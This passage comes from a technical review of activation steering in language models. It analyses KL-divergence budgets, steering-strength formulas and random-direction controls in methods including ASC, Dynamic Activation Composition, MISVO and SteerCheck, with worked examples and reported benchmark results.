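None of this is necessary, because the full polynomial is a perfect square, ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)². Setting it equal to ε and taking the square root leaves a quadratic equation, aγ + ½Lγ² = 2√ε, with the solution

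γ = ( √(a² + 4L√ε) − a ) / L

With a = 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.001, the quadratic gives γ ≈ 0.0307. In the paper's version, β = 0.004, x = 0.0614 and γ_raw = 0.0307, which the safety factor reduces to about 0.0302, a negligible difference here.

With more curvature, the safety factor makes the strength from the paper's formula much too low. For a = 1 and L = 10, a limit of 0.03 nats gives 0.10 by the paper's formula and 0.18 by the quadratic. Raising the limit to 0.2 nats should permit stronger steering, and the quadratic gives 0.33, but the paper's formula gives zero, as it does whenever x reaches 4. Azizi and colleagues consider such values of x outside the practical range, which is plausible at a limit of 0.001 nats but less so at the larger limits common elsewhere.

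### How well the compression worked

Azizi and colleagues tested ASC on three reasoning models, using the 500 competition maths problems in MATH500 and the grade-school maths word problems in GSM8K. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result without steering, then with ASC.

| Model | γ | MATH500 accuracy (%) | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
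| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.275 | 88.8 → 89.0 | 3984 → 1543 | 88.6 → 88.6 | 1080 → 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 0.46 | 89.2 → 89.2 | 3554 → 2353 | 89.1 → 89.3 | 2610 → 850 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.50 | 93.8 → 94.2 | 4508 → 2222 | 96.5 → 96.4 | 1530 → 830 |

The reasoning became 34% to 67% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. Chain of Draft, a prompt that limits each reasoning step to five words, came close in some cases (550 tokens on GSM8K for the Qwen model, compared with 536 for ASC) but was well behind in others. The calibration questions came from the same two benchmarks, but this probably explains little of the success. In the Qwen model, a vector from GSM8K shortened MATH500 answers to 1631 tokens at 88.8% accuracy, nearly as good as the result with a vector from MATH500.

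These results show that the vector works at the chosen strengths. The evidence for the formula comes from a sweep of γ from 0 (no steering) to 0.5, using the Qwen model on MATH500. As γ increased, the reasoning at first became much shorter with little loss of accuracy. Beyond a certain strength, accuracy fell sharply while the reasoning kept getting shorter. The computed strength, 0.275, was close to where this sharp fall began.

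One sweep on one model provides limited support for the formula, and the agreement depends on the choice of ε. When curvature is small, the strength is proportional to √ε, so a limit of 0.01 nats would have given about 0.87, far past the end of the sweep, and a limit of 0.0001 would have given about 0.09. The derivation gives no reason to prefer 0.001. The formula converts a KL limit into a strength, but someone still has to find out what limit is acceptable for a given task.

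### Whether the limit really holds

The bound holds for an input only if a and L are at least as large as that input's true values. Azizi and colleagues estimate both from 50 activations, using the median for a and the 95th percentile for L. About half of the calibration activations therefore have an a above the estimate. If an activation's a is twice the median and curvature is small, its bound is about four times the limit. They also measure the second derivative at the unsteered activation, whereas the proof needs its maximum along the path from 0 to γ. Using the largest observed a would be safer, but it still wouldn't guarantee the bound for activations outside the sample.

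The bound also leaves out the effect of steering earlier tokens. The derivation changes only the current token's activation and treats everything else as fixed. But ASC steers every generated token, and the attention blocks in later layers take in information from those earlier, steered tokens.

The proof also assumes that v has length 1, but ASC adds the raw difference between averages. This is harmless if a and L come from derivatives along the same raw vector. If they come from derivatives along a unit vector, the computed strength is wrong by a factor equal to the raw vector's length.

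So the true KL can exceed the limit. It can also be far below the limit, because ‖Δz‖ includes logit changes that hardly affect the probabilities. For example, if steering adds 0.01 to every logit in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the distribution doesn't change and the true KL is zero, but ‖Δz‖² is 10 and the bound is 2.5 nats.

Subtracting the average change would fix the previous example, but the bound can still be far too loose. If each logit moves up or down independently by about 0.01, the bound is again about 2.5 nats, while the true KL is typically no more than 0.00005 nats. The bound is then typically at least 50,000 times the true KL. Since KL grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small, the computed strength would be more than 200 times too small. The bound is tight only when two tokens share nearly all the probability equally and steering pushes their logits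 in opposite directions.

The exact formula in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* avoids both problems because it uses the variance of the logit changes instead of their length. But evaluating that variance only at the unsteered distribution gives the quadratic approximation again, which is not an upper bound.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, found the computed strength "overly conservative" when they applied ASC to another model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the same 0.001-nat limit. Steering did not shorten responses, whose average length went from 6675 tokens to 6715 on MATH-500 and from 4324 to 4349 on CodeMMLU, a programming benchmark. Sun and colleagues were testing ASC as a competitor to their own method and used their own pairs of verbose and concise solutions, so a weaker vector may partly explain this result. But such a loose bound would also be expected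 to give a strength too small to change response length.

It is harder to explain why ASC had such large effects in the original experiments. At 0.001 nats, the bound requires aγ + ½Lγ² to be at most 0.063. With γ = 0.275, a must be below 0.23 even if there is no curvature. Under this limit, no logit could move by more than 0.063, and the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities could change by at most about 9%. Small shifts can add up over thousands of tokens, but a 61% cut in length is a large effect for shifts of that size. Azizi and colleagues don't report a, L, or the KL they reached. Measuring KL at γ = 0.275 would show whether the limit held.

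In the 2026 version of the paper, *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues learn the steering vector by optimizing it on 100 pairs of solutions while keeping the KL within a set budget. The abstract reports up to 69.4% fewer tokens across five benchmarks and no longer mentions a closed-form strength. Constraining KL directly avoids the looseness of the formula, but it controls KL only on the text used for the optimization.

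### Token probabilities at any strength

An upper bound on KL doesn't show which tokens gain probability. The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives that information for strengths of any size, but for a much simpler model than a transformer.

In their simplified setting, the vocabulary divides into groups of equal size, one for each concept, and every context contains tokens from only one group. A token has one fixed probability after contexts from its own group and a lower one after all other contexts. The model has no layers or normalization. It stores one vector for each context and multiplies that vector by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning the model's probabilities exactly equal the frequencies in its training data.

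The steering vector is the average vector for contexts that show the target concept, minus the average for contexts that don't. Because the logits are linear in the context vector, steering at strength γ adds γM(z) to the logit of token z, apart from a constant that all tokens share. Here

M(z) = mean of ln p(z) over the positive contexts − mean of ln p(z) over the negative contexts

The steered probability q(z) is then p(z)e^{γM(z)}, divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Its derivative is

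dq(z)/dγ = q(z) (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M under the steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own score M(z) is above the average. The average itself rises with γ, because its derivative is the variance of M. This is why most tokens rise and then fall: the average eventually overtakes their scores. It overtakes tokens outside the target concept first, because their scores are zero or below, while target tokens have positive scores. The token with the highest score keeps rising, and the one with the lowest score only falls.

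In a three-token example, the target concept is joy, and the unsteered model gives "ecstatic" 10%, "pleased" 20% and "table" 70%. Their scores M(z) are 2, 1 and 0. From the formula for q, the exact KL(unsteered ‖ steered) is ln Σ p(z)e^{γM(z)} − 0.4γ, where 0.4 is the average score before steering. The last column gives the quadratic approximation, ½γ² times 0.44, the variance of the scores before steering.

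| Strength γ | "ecstatic" | "pleased" | "table" | Exact KL (nats) | Quadratic approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 25% | 54% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 9% | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% | 4.14 | 3.52 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 13.7 | 22.0 |

The probability of "pleased" peaks just below strength 1, even though the word belongs to the target concept. The quadratic approximation underestimates KL at moderate strengths, because steering at first spreads probability more evenly and raises the variance. It overestimates KL at strength 10, where one token has nearly all the probability and each further unit of strength adds only 1.6 nats.

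### Concept probability and cross-entropy

A concept's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of its tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's total probability always increases with γ, along a roughly S-shaped curve. In the example it goes from 30% to 65% at strength 1 and 91% at strength 2. The probability of most other concepts goes to zero at very large strengths. (The paper's text describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.) Since the target concept becomes more likely even while the output collapses onto a single word, choosing the right strength requires a measure of quality as well as the amount of target content.

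Their measure of quality is cross-entropy, the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The theorem gives its increase at small strengths:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½γ² × (average variance of M over contexts)

Under perfect training, this increase is exactly the average KL(unsteered ‖ steered) over the training contexts, at every strength, because the unsteered model's probabilities equal the true next-token frequencies. Averaging over the real next tokens is therefore the same as averaging over the model's predictions. The theorem restates the square law with the logit changes written in terms of the training data.

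Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily worsens overall performance follows only if the model is perfectly trained. For an imperfect model, the change in cross-entropy generally also has a term linear in the steering strength, so a very small push along v, in one direction or the other, should slightly improve its predictions. A limit on the increase in cross-entropy could therefore allow a larger change in the output distribution than a KL limit of the same size.

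### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and steered them towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each concept, they averaged activations over 500 texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over 500 texts that either expressed the opposite or had been generated by the model from an empty prompt.

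Of the eight tokens that were most probable at strength 200, most rose in probability and then fell, as the theory predicts, while a few kept rising. The predictions were less accurate for early layers, where the tokens that came to dominate often had little to do with the concept. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M scores will dominate. This was generally not the case when steering at an intermediate layer, and held only at the last layer, where a transformer is closest to the simplified model. The theory therefore predicts the general shape of the curves in real models better than it predicts which token will dominate.

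To estimate concept probability, another model, Gemma 3 12B, judged whether the concept was present in each of 32 completions per prompt, for 12 prompts at every strength. Most curves were S-shaped, though less cleanly for difficult concepts such as lying. Some rose early, dipped and rose again. One such curve came from steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil, where the judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed much of the early rise.

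The cross-entropy results were the most consistent. Every model's curve was U-shaped around zero strength, so any linear term was too small to matter. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell as steering towards evil became stronger.

At large strengths, KL levels off in a transformer, whereas in the simplified model it grows linearly without limit. The nearly straight KL curves between multipliers of 5 and 20 in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* may fall in the range before KL levels off. ASC's bound grows with the fourth power of the strength, so it becomes useless well before that range.

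KL can still be a useful warning sign at these strengths. In the probe-prompting experiments, a very high KL was good evidence that steering had destroyed the output, but a lower KL was weak evidence of success. All seven successful interventions had a KL below 12 nats, as did twelve that were scored as failures, although three of those twelve had produced the right output.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the model degenerates, for example before its output stops depending on the prompt. They then suggest searching below that limit for the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the increase in cross-entropy under a set threshold. They also found that the peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, so they recommend adapting the strength to the prompt.

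## KL token by token and over a whole response

The right steering strength can also change within a single response. A model that has already written ten words in Italian will probably continue in Italian without further steering. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) was an early paper that used KL divergence to reset the strength at every token.

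### Dynamic Activation Composition

Scalena and colleagues steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese, towards safe or unsafe answers, and towards a formal or informal style. They computed steering vectors as mean differences, as in CAA, but used a separate vector for each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) at each generation step.

The first experiments used three fixed schedules. Steering only the first token mostly failed. In one attempt at Italian, the model opened with "Due", which is Italian for "two", but continued in English as "Due to the arid climate". Steering at a constant strength kept the model in Italian, but at strength 4 the answer was nonsense made of Italian words. Lowering the strength steadily to zero over the response preserved fluency better, though the best starting strength still depended on the property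 being steered.

Dynamic Activation Composition replaces the schedule with a calculation at each token:

1. Run the model on the text so far, once unsteered and once at strength 2.
2. From each of the two distributions, take the most likely tokens until they hold a set share of the probability, called p_top. Pool the two sets of tokens.
3. Rescale both distributions to sum to one over the pool, and compute KL(unsteered ‖ steered).
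4. Steer this token at strength α = min(KL, 2).

This rule raises the strength, up to the cap of 2, when a vector moves the output further, whereas a KL budget would lower it. Scalena and colleagues treat KL as a sign of how much steering is still needed. If the text so far already shows the property, steering barely changes the next token and the strength falls to nearly zero.

The pooling step makes the rule behave much like a switch. The main experiments used a p_top of 0.4. If the same token is the most likely one in both runs and has at least 40% in each, the pool contains only that token and the KL is exactly zero. Steering that cut the token's probability from 95% to 45% would count as no change, provided no other token overtook it. But if the unsteered model gives "Two" 90% and "Due" 0.1%, and steering changes these to 2% and 80%, the KL over the pool is 3.7 nats and the rule sets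 the steering strength to its maximum of 2.

Using a number of nats as a multiplier is also arbitrary, because measuring KL in bits instead would raise every strength below the cap by 44%.

When Scalena and colleagues steered toward a language and either unsafe answers or an informal style, the dynamic rule in most cases gave the best trade-off between showing both properties and keeping perplexity low. The steering strength fell sharply after the first few tokens. It was highest at the start of Italian responses, but in unsafe answers the rule also strongly steered some later tokens closely related to the request.

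A lower p_top produced a higher initial spike. A high p_top brings in many tokens that both runs consider unlikely, so the rule underestimates the steering needed. With p_top at 0.95, one answer that should have been in French came out in English. Scalena and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best across tasks.

These results come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts answers that the unsteered model wrote after seeing examples of the property, which isn't quite the same as fluency. In one Italian example, the dynamic rule with p_top at 0.5 and a constant strength of 1 both raised this perplexity by 1.13, while a constant strength of 2 raised it by only 0.54.

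### KL as a limit on strength

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, describe their calibration as a simplified version of this method, but their rule does nearly the opposite. They steer agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as finding objects in a simulated house. For each new task, they retrieve eight similar past tasks and build a steering vector from the differences between good and bad behaviour on them. They then choose

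α = the largest candidate strength for which KL(unsteered ‖ steered) ≤ ε

The table below compares the two rules, taking strength 2 as full strength and setting ε to 0.1 nats for illustration. The comparison leaves out the pooling step and allows any strength up to 2 under the second rule. The resulting KL values are estimates from the square law.

| KL at full strength (nats) | Strength, dynamic rule | Resulting KL | Strength, KL limit | Resulting KL |
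|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.1 |

When full-strength steering would produce a KL divergence of 3 nats, the dynamic rule allows all of it, while the limit cuts the strength by more than 80%. When the divergence would be only 0.05 nats, the dynamic rule almost stops steering, while the limit allows full strength.

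A shift of 3 nats might be the switch from English to Italian that the user wants or the start of gibberish, and the KL value alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose the unsteered model would almost never begin in Italian. The formula for moving probability onto a new token, −ln(1 − s), then implies that a limit of 0.1 nats on the first token allows an Italian opening at most 9.5% of the time. The dynamic rule permits the switch, but its only protection against gibberish is the cap on strength.

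Zhao and colleagues describe the vector as constant during generation, so they seem to choose the strength once per task. Their method needs about 293 milliseconds before the first token, including about 130 to choose the strength. Giving the agent written instructions from memory takes the same total time. On average over four agent benchmarks, their method raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 30.6 to 36.3, while ordinary CAA lowered it to 22.8. This is weak evidence about the effect of the KL limit, because the two methods also use different vectors.

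### Adding up KL over a response

Both rules look at one next-token distribution at a time. To get the KL for a whole response, let P(y) be the probability that one model writes the response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a given prompt, and Q(y) the probability that another model does. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) = Σ_t ln( p(y_t | y_<t) / q(y_t | y_<t) )

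Here y_<t is the text before token t. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of this sum over responses written by the first model. For each term, hold the preceding text fixed and average over the next token. The result is the ordinary next-token KL at that point. Averaging over the preceding text then gives the chain rule:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t E[ KL( p(· | y_<t) ‖ q(· | y_<t) ) ], with y_<t written by the first model

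If the next-token KL averages 0.1 nats over a 200-token response, the KL for the whole response is 20 nats. A typical response from the first model is then about e²⁰, or 485 million, times less probable under the second. No single token has to look unusual, but anyone who could compute both models' probabilities could usually tell which model wrote the response.

Even the 0.001-nat limit that Azizi and colleagues used when shortening chains of thought adds up to about 4 nats over 3984 tokens, the average length of an unsteered MATH500 solution from their Qwen model. A 16-token horizon, like the one Luo and colleagues use, leaves out most of that total.

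Researchers can't feasibly compute the exact KL over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate averages ln(P/Q) over a few sampled responses, but it is noisy and can be negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, instead add up the exact next-token KL at every position of the sampled text. They prove that this estimate is also correct on average and that its variance is never higher than that of the simplest estimate.

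### Which model wrote the preceding text

The chain rule requires text generated by the model named first in the KL, which is the unsteered model for KL(unsteered ‖ steered) and the steered model for KL(steered ‖ unsteered).

Measuring KL on the wrong text can change the result a lot. Suppose a 200-token response stays in the language it starts in, either English or Italian. The unsteered model starts in Italian 0.1% of the time, and the steered model does so 90% of the time. After an English start, the two models differ by 0.1 nats per token, because the vector still makes Italian tokens more likely. After an Italian start, they differ by only 0.01 nats per token.

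The choice of language contributes 5.9 nats to KL(steered ‖ unsteered). On text from the steered model, which is mostly Italian, the other 199 tokens add 3.8 nats, for a total of 9.7. On text from the unsteered model, they add 19.9 nats, and the total would be 25.8. Using text from the unsteered model can also underestimate the KL. If steering eventually leads the model into a loop of repeated phrases, that text will probably never reach the loop, and the measured KL won't include the loop's contribution.

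Unsteered text makes steering vectors easier to compare because every vector is measured on the same text. With KL(steered ‖ unsteered), each vector produces its own text, so a vector that shortens responses can have a lower total KL because there are fewer tokens to add up. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, but it also hides that a longer response can drift further.

Steering fewer tokens can also limit the total KL. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) fixes the share of tokens that a method may steer and keeps the strength constant, so that methods differ only in which tokens they choose. This equalizes the number of interventions but not the KL, because steering at the same strength can produce far more KL at one token than at another.

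### Minimally Invasive Steering

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* puts the KL of the whole response into the objective. The method, called MISVO, doesn't start from a fixed steering vector for a behaviour. For each prompt, it searches for a separate vector u_t at every position t of the response, and adds it to the final vector just before the unembedding matrix. The aim is to maximize

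E[ R(y) ] − λ KL( steered ‖ reference )

The reference is the unsteered model, R(y) is a reward for the response, such as a score from another model, and λ sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence. Both terms are averages over responses from the steered model, so the same samples could in principle be used to estimate both. Taking the two distributions in this order also penalizes nonsense tokens heavily.

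If the search could choose any distribution, the best one would give each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^{R/λ}. Steering vectors generally can't produce that distribution exactly, so the objective selects the steered model closest to it.

The difficulty is that u_t affects the total KL in two ways. It changes the distribution at token t, and it changes the text that follows, which alters the KL at every later token. In the Italian example, pushing the first token towards Italian raises the KL at that token but lowers it later, because the two models differ less after an Italian start. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) draws the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where whole-response KL penalizes a token for the divergence of all later tokens, while token-level KL penalizes it only for its own.

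Estimating the effect on later tokens from samples is noisy, so MISVO leaves it out. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), adding up token-level gradients is also a popular way to handle KL when training language models. MISVO then replaces the KL with a quadratic penalty:

penalty = ½ Σ_t u_tᵀ F̄_t u_t

F̄_t is the Fisher matrix of the softmax at position t, averaged over text from the reference model. The penalty approximates the exact next-token KL with the square law, and it uses text from the reference model where the chain rule requires text from the steered model. With these approximations, F̄_t stays fixed throughout the search. The method estimates it from the first batch of responses, when all the steering vectors are still zero, without storing the full matrix.

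For small vectors, the gradient of this penalty is close to the gradient of the true KL. The paper proves that the error is at most quadratic in the size of the vectors, whereas the gradient is linear. If every vector becomes ten times shorter, the gradient shrinks about tenfold and the error bound shrinks a hundredfold. The neglected effect on later tokens is small because the KL at each of those tokens is also quadratic in the size of the vectors. The result gives no guarantee for large vectors. It holds for a fixed response length, and the error bound grows as the response gets longer.

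### What MISVO achieved

For the smaller models, the search ran for 16 rounds of 16 responses. Each round changed the vectors to favour tokens from responses with above-average rewards, while the penalty pulled the vectors back. The method returned the best response across all rounds. The main baseline, Best-of-N, drew the same number of responses from the unsteered model and kept the best. Another baseline, AISP, also optimizes vectors just before the unembedding matrix.

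On 500 open-ended prompts, MISVO earned a higher average reward than both baselines with three of four models. With LFM2.5-1.2B, for example, it scored 9.29, compared with 9.09 for AISP and 8.70 for Best-of-N. AISP won with Llama 3 8B, by 11.07 to 10.80. On 120 programming problems, MISVO passed the most tests with two of three models and tied with Best-of-N on the third, at 73.3%.

The comparison gives every method the same number of responses but not equal computing time. With LFM2.5-1.2B, MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and Best-of-N took 24, so Best-of-N could have drawn about twice as many responses in the same time. On the open-ended prompts, the model that guided the search also did the final scoring, so some of the gain may come from exploiting quirks in that model's scoring.

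A smaller test on 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B measured how far each method moved the output distribution:

| Method | Reward | Total vector length | KL (nats per response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2632 | 303.9 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Squared-length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

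The Fisher penalty shortened the vectors and also seems to have moved them into directions that disturb the output less. The total length of MISVO's vectors was 28% below that of the search without a penalty. If KL grew with the square of the length, this alone would have reduced KL from 162 to about 83 nats, but it fell to 47.5. Length predicted KL even less well for AISP, whose vectors were 5.5 times as long as those from the search without a penalty but whose KL was only 1.9 times as high.

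Since responses had at most 512 tokens, a KL of 47.5 nats is still at least 0.09 nats per token, near the upper end of the usual budgets for fixed steering vectors. At that level, the square law may already be inaccurate for some tokens. The measurement also uses text from the reference model, so it isn't the whole-response KL in MISVO's objective, which could be higher or lower, as in the Italian example.

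The direct KL penalty did surprisingly poorly, with both a lower reward and a higher KL than MISVO. Noise in the sampled gradient is a plausible cause, but the experiments don't isolate it. More accurate versions of the Fisher matrix didn't help either. In a separate run on 500 prompts, the fixed matrix gave a reward of 9.26. Averaging over text from the steered model gave 9.06, and also updating the token probabilities gave 8.92. These figures come from a single random seed.

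The results also do not show that a Fisher penalty is better than a squared-length penalty at the same KL. The version with the length penalty hardly steered at all (its KL was 0.92 nats), and a weight of 1 is far stricter for squared length than for KL. For MISVO's final vectors, half the squared length is about 58,000, while the measured KL is 47.5. A fair test would adjust each penalty's weight until both versions reached the same KL, then compare their rewards.

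## Comparing a steering vector with random directions at equal KL

A steering vector may change a behaviour because it represents the intended concept, or because the behaviour is easy to disturb and any perturbation of similar strength would have changed it. The usual test is to add random vectors of the same length and check whether they change the behaviour less.

Comparisons with random vectors are common in research on introspection, which asks whether language models can tell that someone has altered their activations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept vector made a "yes" answer 21.1 percentage points more likely on average, compared with 0.24 points for random noise of the same length. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked three models where in a text the change had occurred. Their accuracy was between 0% and 6.7% for random vectors,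 far lower than for concept vectors of the same length. Both studies conclude that the effect is specific to concepts.

A random vector may disturb the model less than a meaningful vector of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added vectors at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and measured KL over about two million tokens of web text. Directions chosen uniformly at random changed the predictions less than equally long vectors that followed the natural variation of the activations, and less than the feature directions of sparse autoencoders. A concept vector could therefore outperform a random one of equal length just because it disrupts the model more.

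Steering with a random vector can also change the result. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered generated text towards and away from a category labelled SOCIAL. Its single random control direction lowered the result by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at 32. A convincing comparison needs many random directions that disturb the model as much as the real vector does.

### How SteerCheck matches directions

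Luo and colleagues designed SteerCheck to make this comparison. They use the blind search described earlier to scale the real vector and every random direction until each produces a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats on neutral prompts. They fixed the statistical tests and thresholds and recorded a digital fingerprint of each direction before looking at any test output.

They match KL instead of length because the square law implies that, at a fixed KL of κ, a behaviour score s changes by Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv), where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The formula also implies that reversing a vector reverses its effect. Since a random direction is as likely as its opposite, the effects of random directions should average to zero.

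The real vector competes with three families of random directions. Isotropic directions are uniformly random. PCA directions are random combinations of the eight directions in which the activations vary most. Sign-randomized directions use the same data as the steering vector itself. CAA averages the differences dᵢ between paired activations, and this family flips the sign of each difference with probability ½ before averaging:

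v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

Sign-randomized directions are meant to be the strictest comparison. They use the same examples and method as the steering vector, but remove the consistent link between the label and the direction.

### The Qwen3-14B audit

In the main audit, Luo and colleagues tested a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using 128 questions with two possible answers. They scored each question by the difference in logits between the answers. The vector raised this score by 4.23 on average, and the reversed vector lowered it by 3.90. They compared these changes with the effects of 960 other directions, 320 from each family.

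| Family | 95th percentile of effect | Directions that beat the real vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The unadjusted p-value is (1 + k)/321, where k is the number of directions that did at least as well as the real vector. The adjustment accounts for testing three families at once. At a threshold of 0.01, the vector passed against the isotropic and PCA families but narrowly failed against the sign-randomized one. Four sign-randomized directions did at least as well as the real vector, and it would have passed if only two had.

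A vector can raise the average score while making some answers much worse, so SteerCheck also tests the seventh-smallest of the 128 changes, roughly the fifth percentile. For the real vector this change was −1.50, and the vector failed against all three families, with adjusted p-values from 0.79 to 0.97. A vector has to pass every test, so the overall verdict was negative. Luo and colleagues hadn't measured how often the tail test would detect a genuinely specific vector, so they caution that this one could still be specific.

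Luo and colleagues preregistered a further study to check whether any vector could pass the test, since failing it would mean little if none could. The study used 512 test items and 999 directions per family. It included a vector that makes the model continue English text in French, where a strong and specific effect should be easy to find, and a vector that reduces toxicity.

| Model | Behaviour | Mean effect | Tail effect | Passed every test |
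|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxicity | 1.12 | −0.29 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxicity | 2.65 | 0.61 | yes |

Both French vectors passed the full set of tests, so passing is possible. But none of the three passing results holds up under a conservative sensitivity check that allows for small violations of the assumptions behind the random sign flips.

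### Near copies among the random directions

The failure against the sign-randomized family is less serious than it seems, because that family contains many near copies of the real vector. About a quarter of its members have a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and nearly one in twenty has a cosine above 0.9. The four members that beat the real vector had cosines of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80.

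Random sign flips leave much of the original direction in the sum. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has length 1 and a component of 0.6 along the average direction. After the flips, the components along that direction add up to a random total with a standard deviation of 0.6 × √100 = 6. The remaining parts of the differences also cancel only partly, and the whole sum has a length of about 10. Its cosine with the original direction is therefore typically around 0.6 in size, positive or negative. With 10,000 pairs, the 6 and 10 become 60 and 100, so more data doesn't reduce the typical cosine.

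In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the unit vector along the average difference and rms is the root mean square over pairs. For the audited vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign flips for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer. The standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions in the audit. All 21 cases came from two related series of Qwen models, so the range may differ elsewhere.

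The p-value remains valid with these near copies if, in the absence of a concept effect, swapping the two members of a pair would make no difference. But the near copies change what a failure means, because a vector that works through its concept should have near copies that work almost as well.

Luo and colleagues also tested how closely a direction must align with ∇s for the comparison to detect it. They built directions with known cosines to ∇s, scaled them to the same KL, and counted a direction as detected if it usually beat the 95th percentile of all three families. A cosine of 0.20 was enough, but 0.15 wasn't. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so the comparison could easily miss a vector as well aligned as this one.

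### How much of the effect is generic

The isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect, even though they were nearly at right angles to it. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the CAA vector produced 73% of its effect. Luo and colleagues conclude that beating isotropic directions shows that direction matters, but doesn't show that the CAA vector is the only one that would work.

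The results for opposite directions suggest that the generic share of the vector's effect is smaller than the roughly one quarter that the first of these figures might suggest. Reversing the direction should change the sign of an effect that depends on the concept, but not the sign of a generic effect of disturbance. Half the difference between the effects at opposite cosines therefore estimates the part that depends on direction, and half their sum estimates the generic part. The first three rows below use the average effects that Luo and colleagues report for groups of directions, and the last uses the real vector and its exact opposite.

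| Size of cosine | Effect if positive | Effect if negative | Half the difference | Half the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | −0.70 | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| about 0.9 | 4.13 | −3.40 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |

The directional part grows almost in proportion to the cosine, as the formula for Δs would suggest if vᵀFv didn't vary too much. The generic part is large for poorly aligned directions and nearly zero for the real vector. The raw effect barely rises between a cosine of 0.5 and 1 because the shrinking generic part offsets most of the growth in the directional part. Directions with a cosine of 0.5 have about half the real vector's effect when measured by the directional part alone, compared with 85% when measured by the raw effect.

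This calculation is tentative because the groups mix all three families, the directions with positive and negative cosines are exact opposites only in the last row, and all the data come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. Running every random direction with both signs would only double the computation and would make the generic part easy to remove.

### Weak directions and long vectors

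One objection to matching KL is that the random vectors may have to be very long. The length needed to reach a given KL is proportional to 1/√(uᵀFu), where u is the unit vector in the direction being added. If one unit of a random direction moves the output a fifth as much as one unit of the concept vector, the random vector has to be five times as long. A concept vector with a relative strength of 0.15 would then be compared with a random vector at 0.75.

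A vector that long can push activations far outside their normal range. The KL budget is set on neutral text, so it doesn't limit the vector's effects on the prompts that test the behaviour. On those prompts, the vector might have erratic effects unlike those of an ordinary disturbance of 0.1 nats.

The generic effect in the audit may be an example. The formula for Δs leaves out a second-order term, which at fixed KL is

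κ · vᵀSv / vᵀFv

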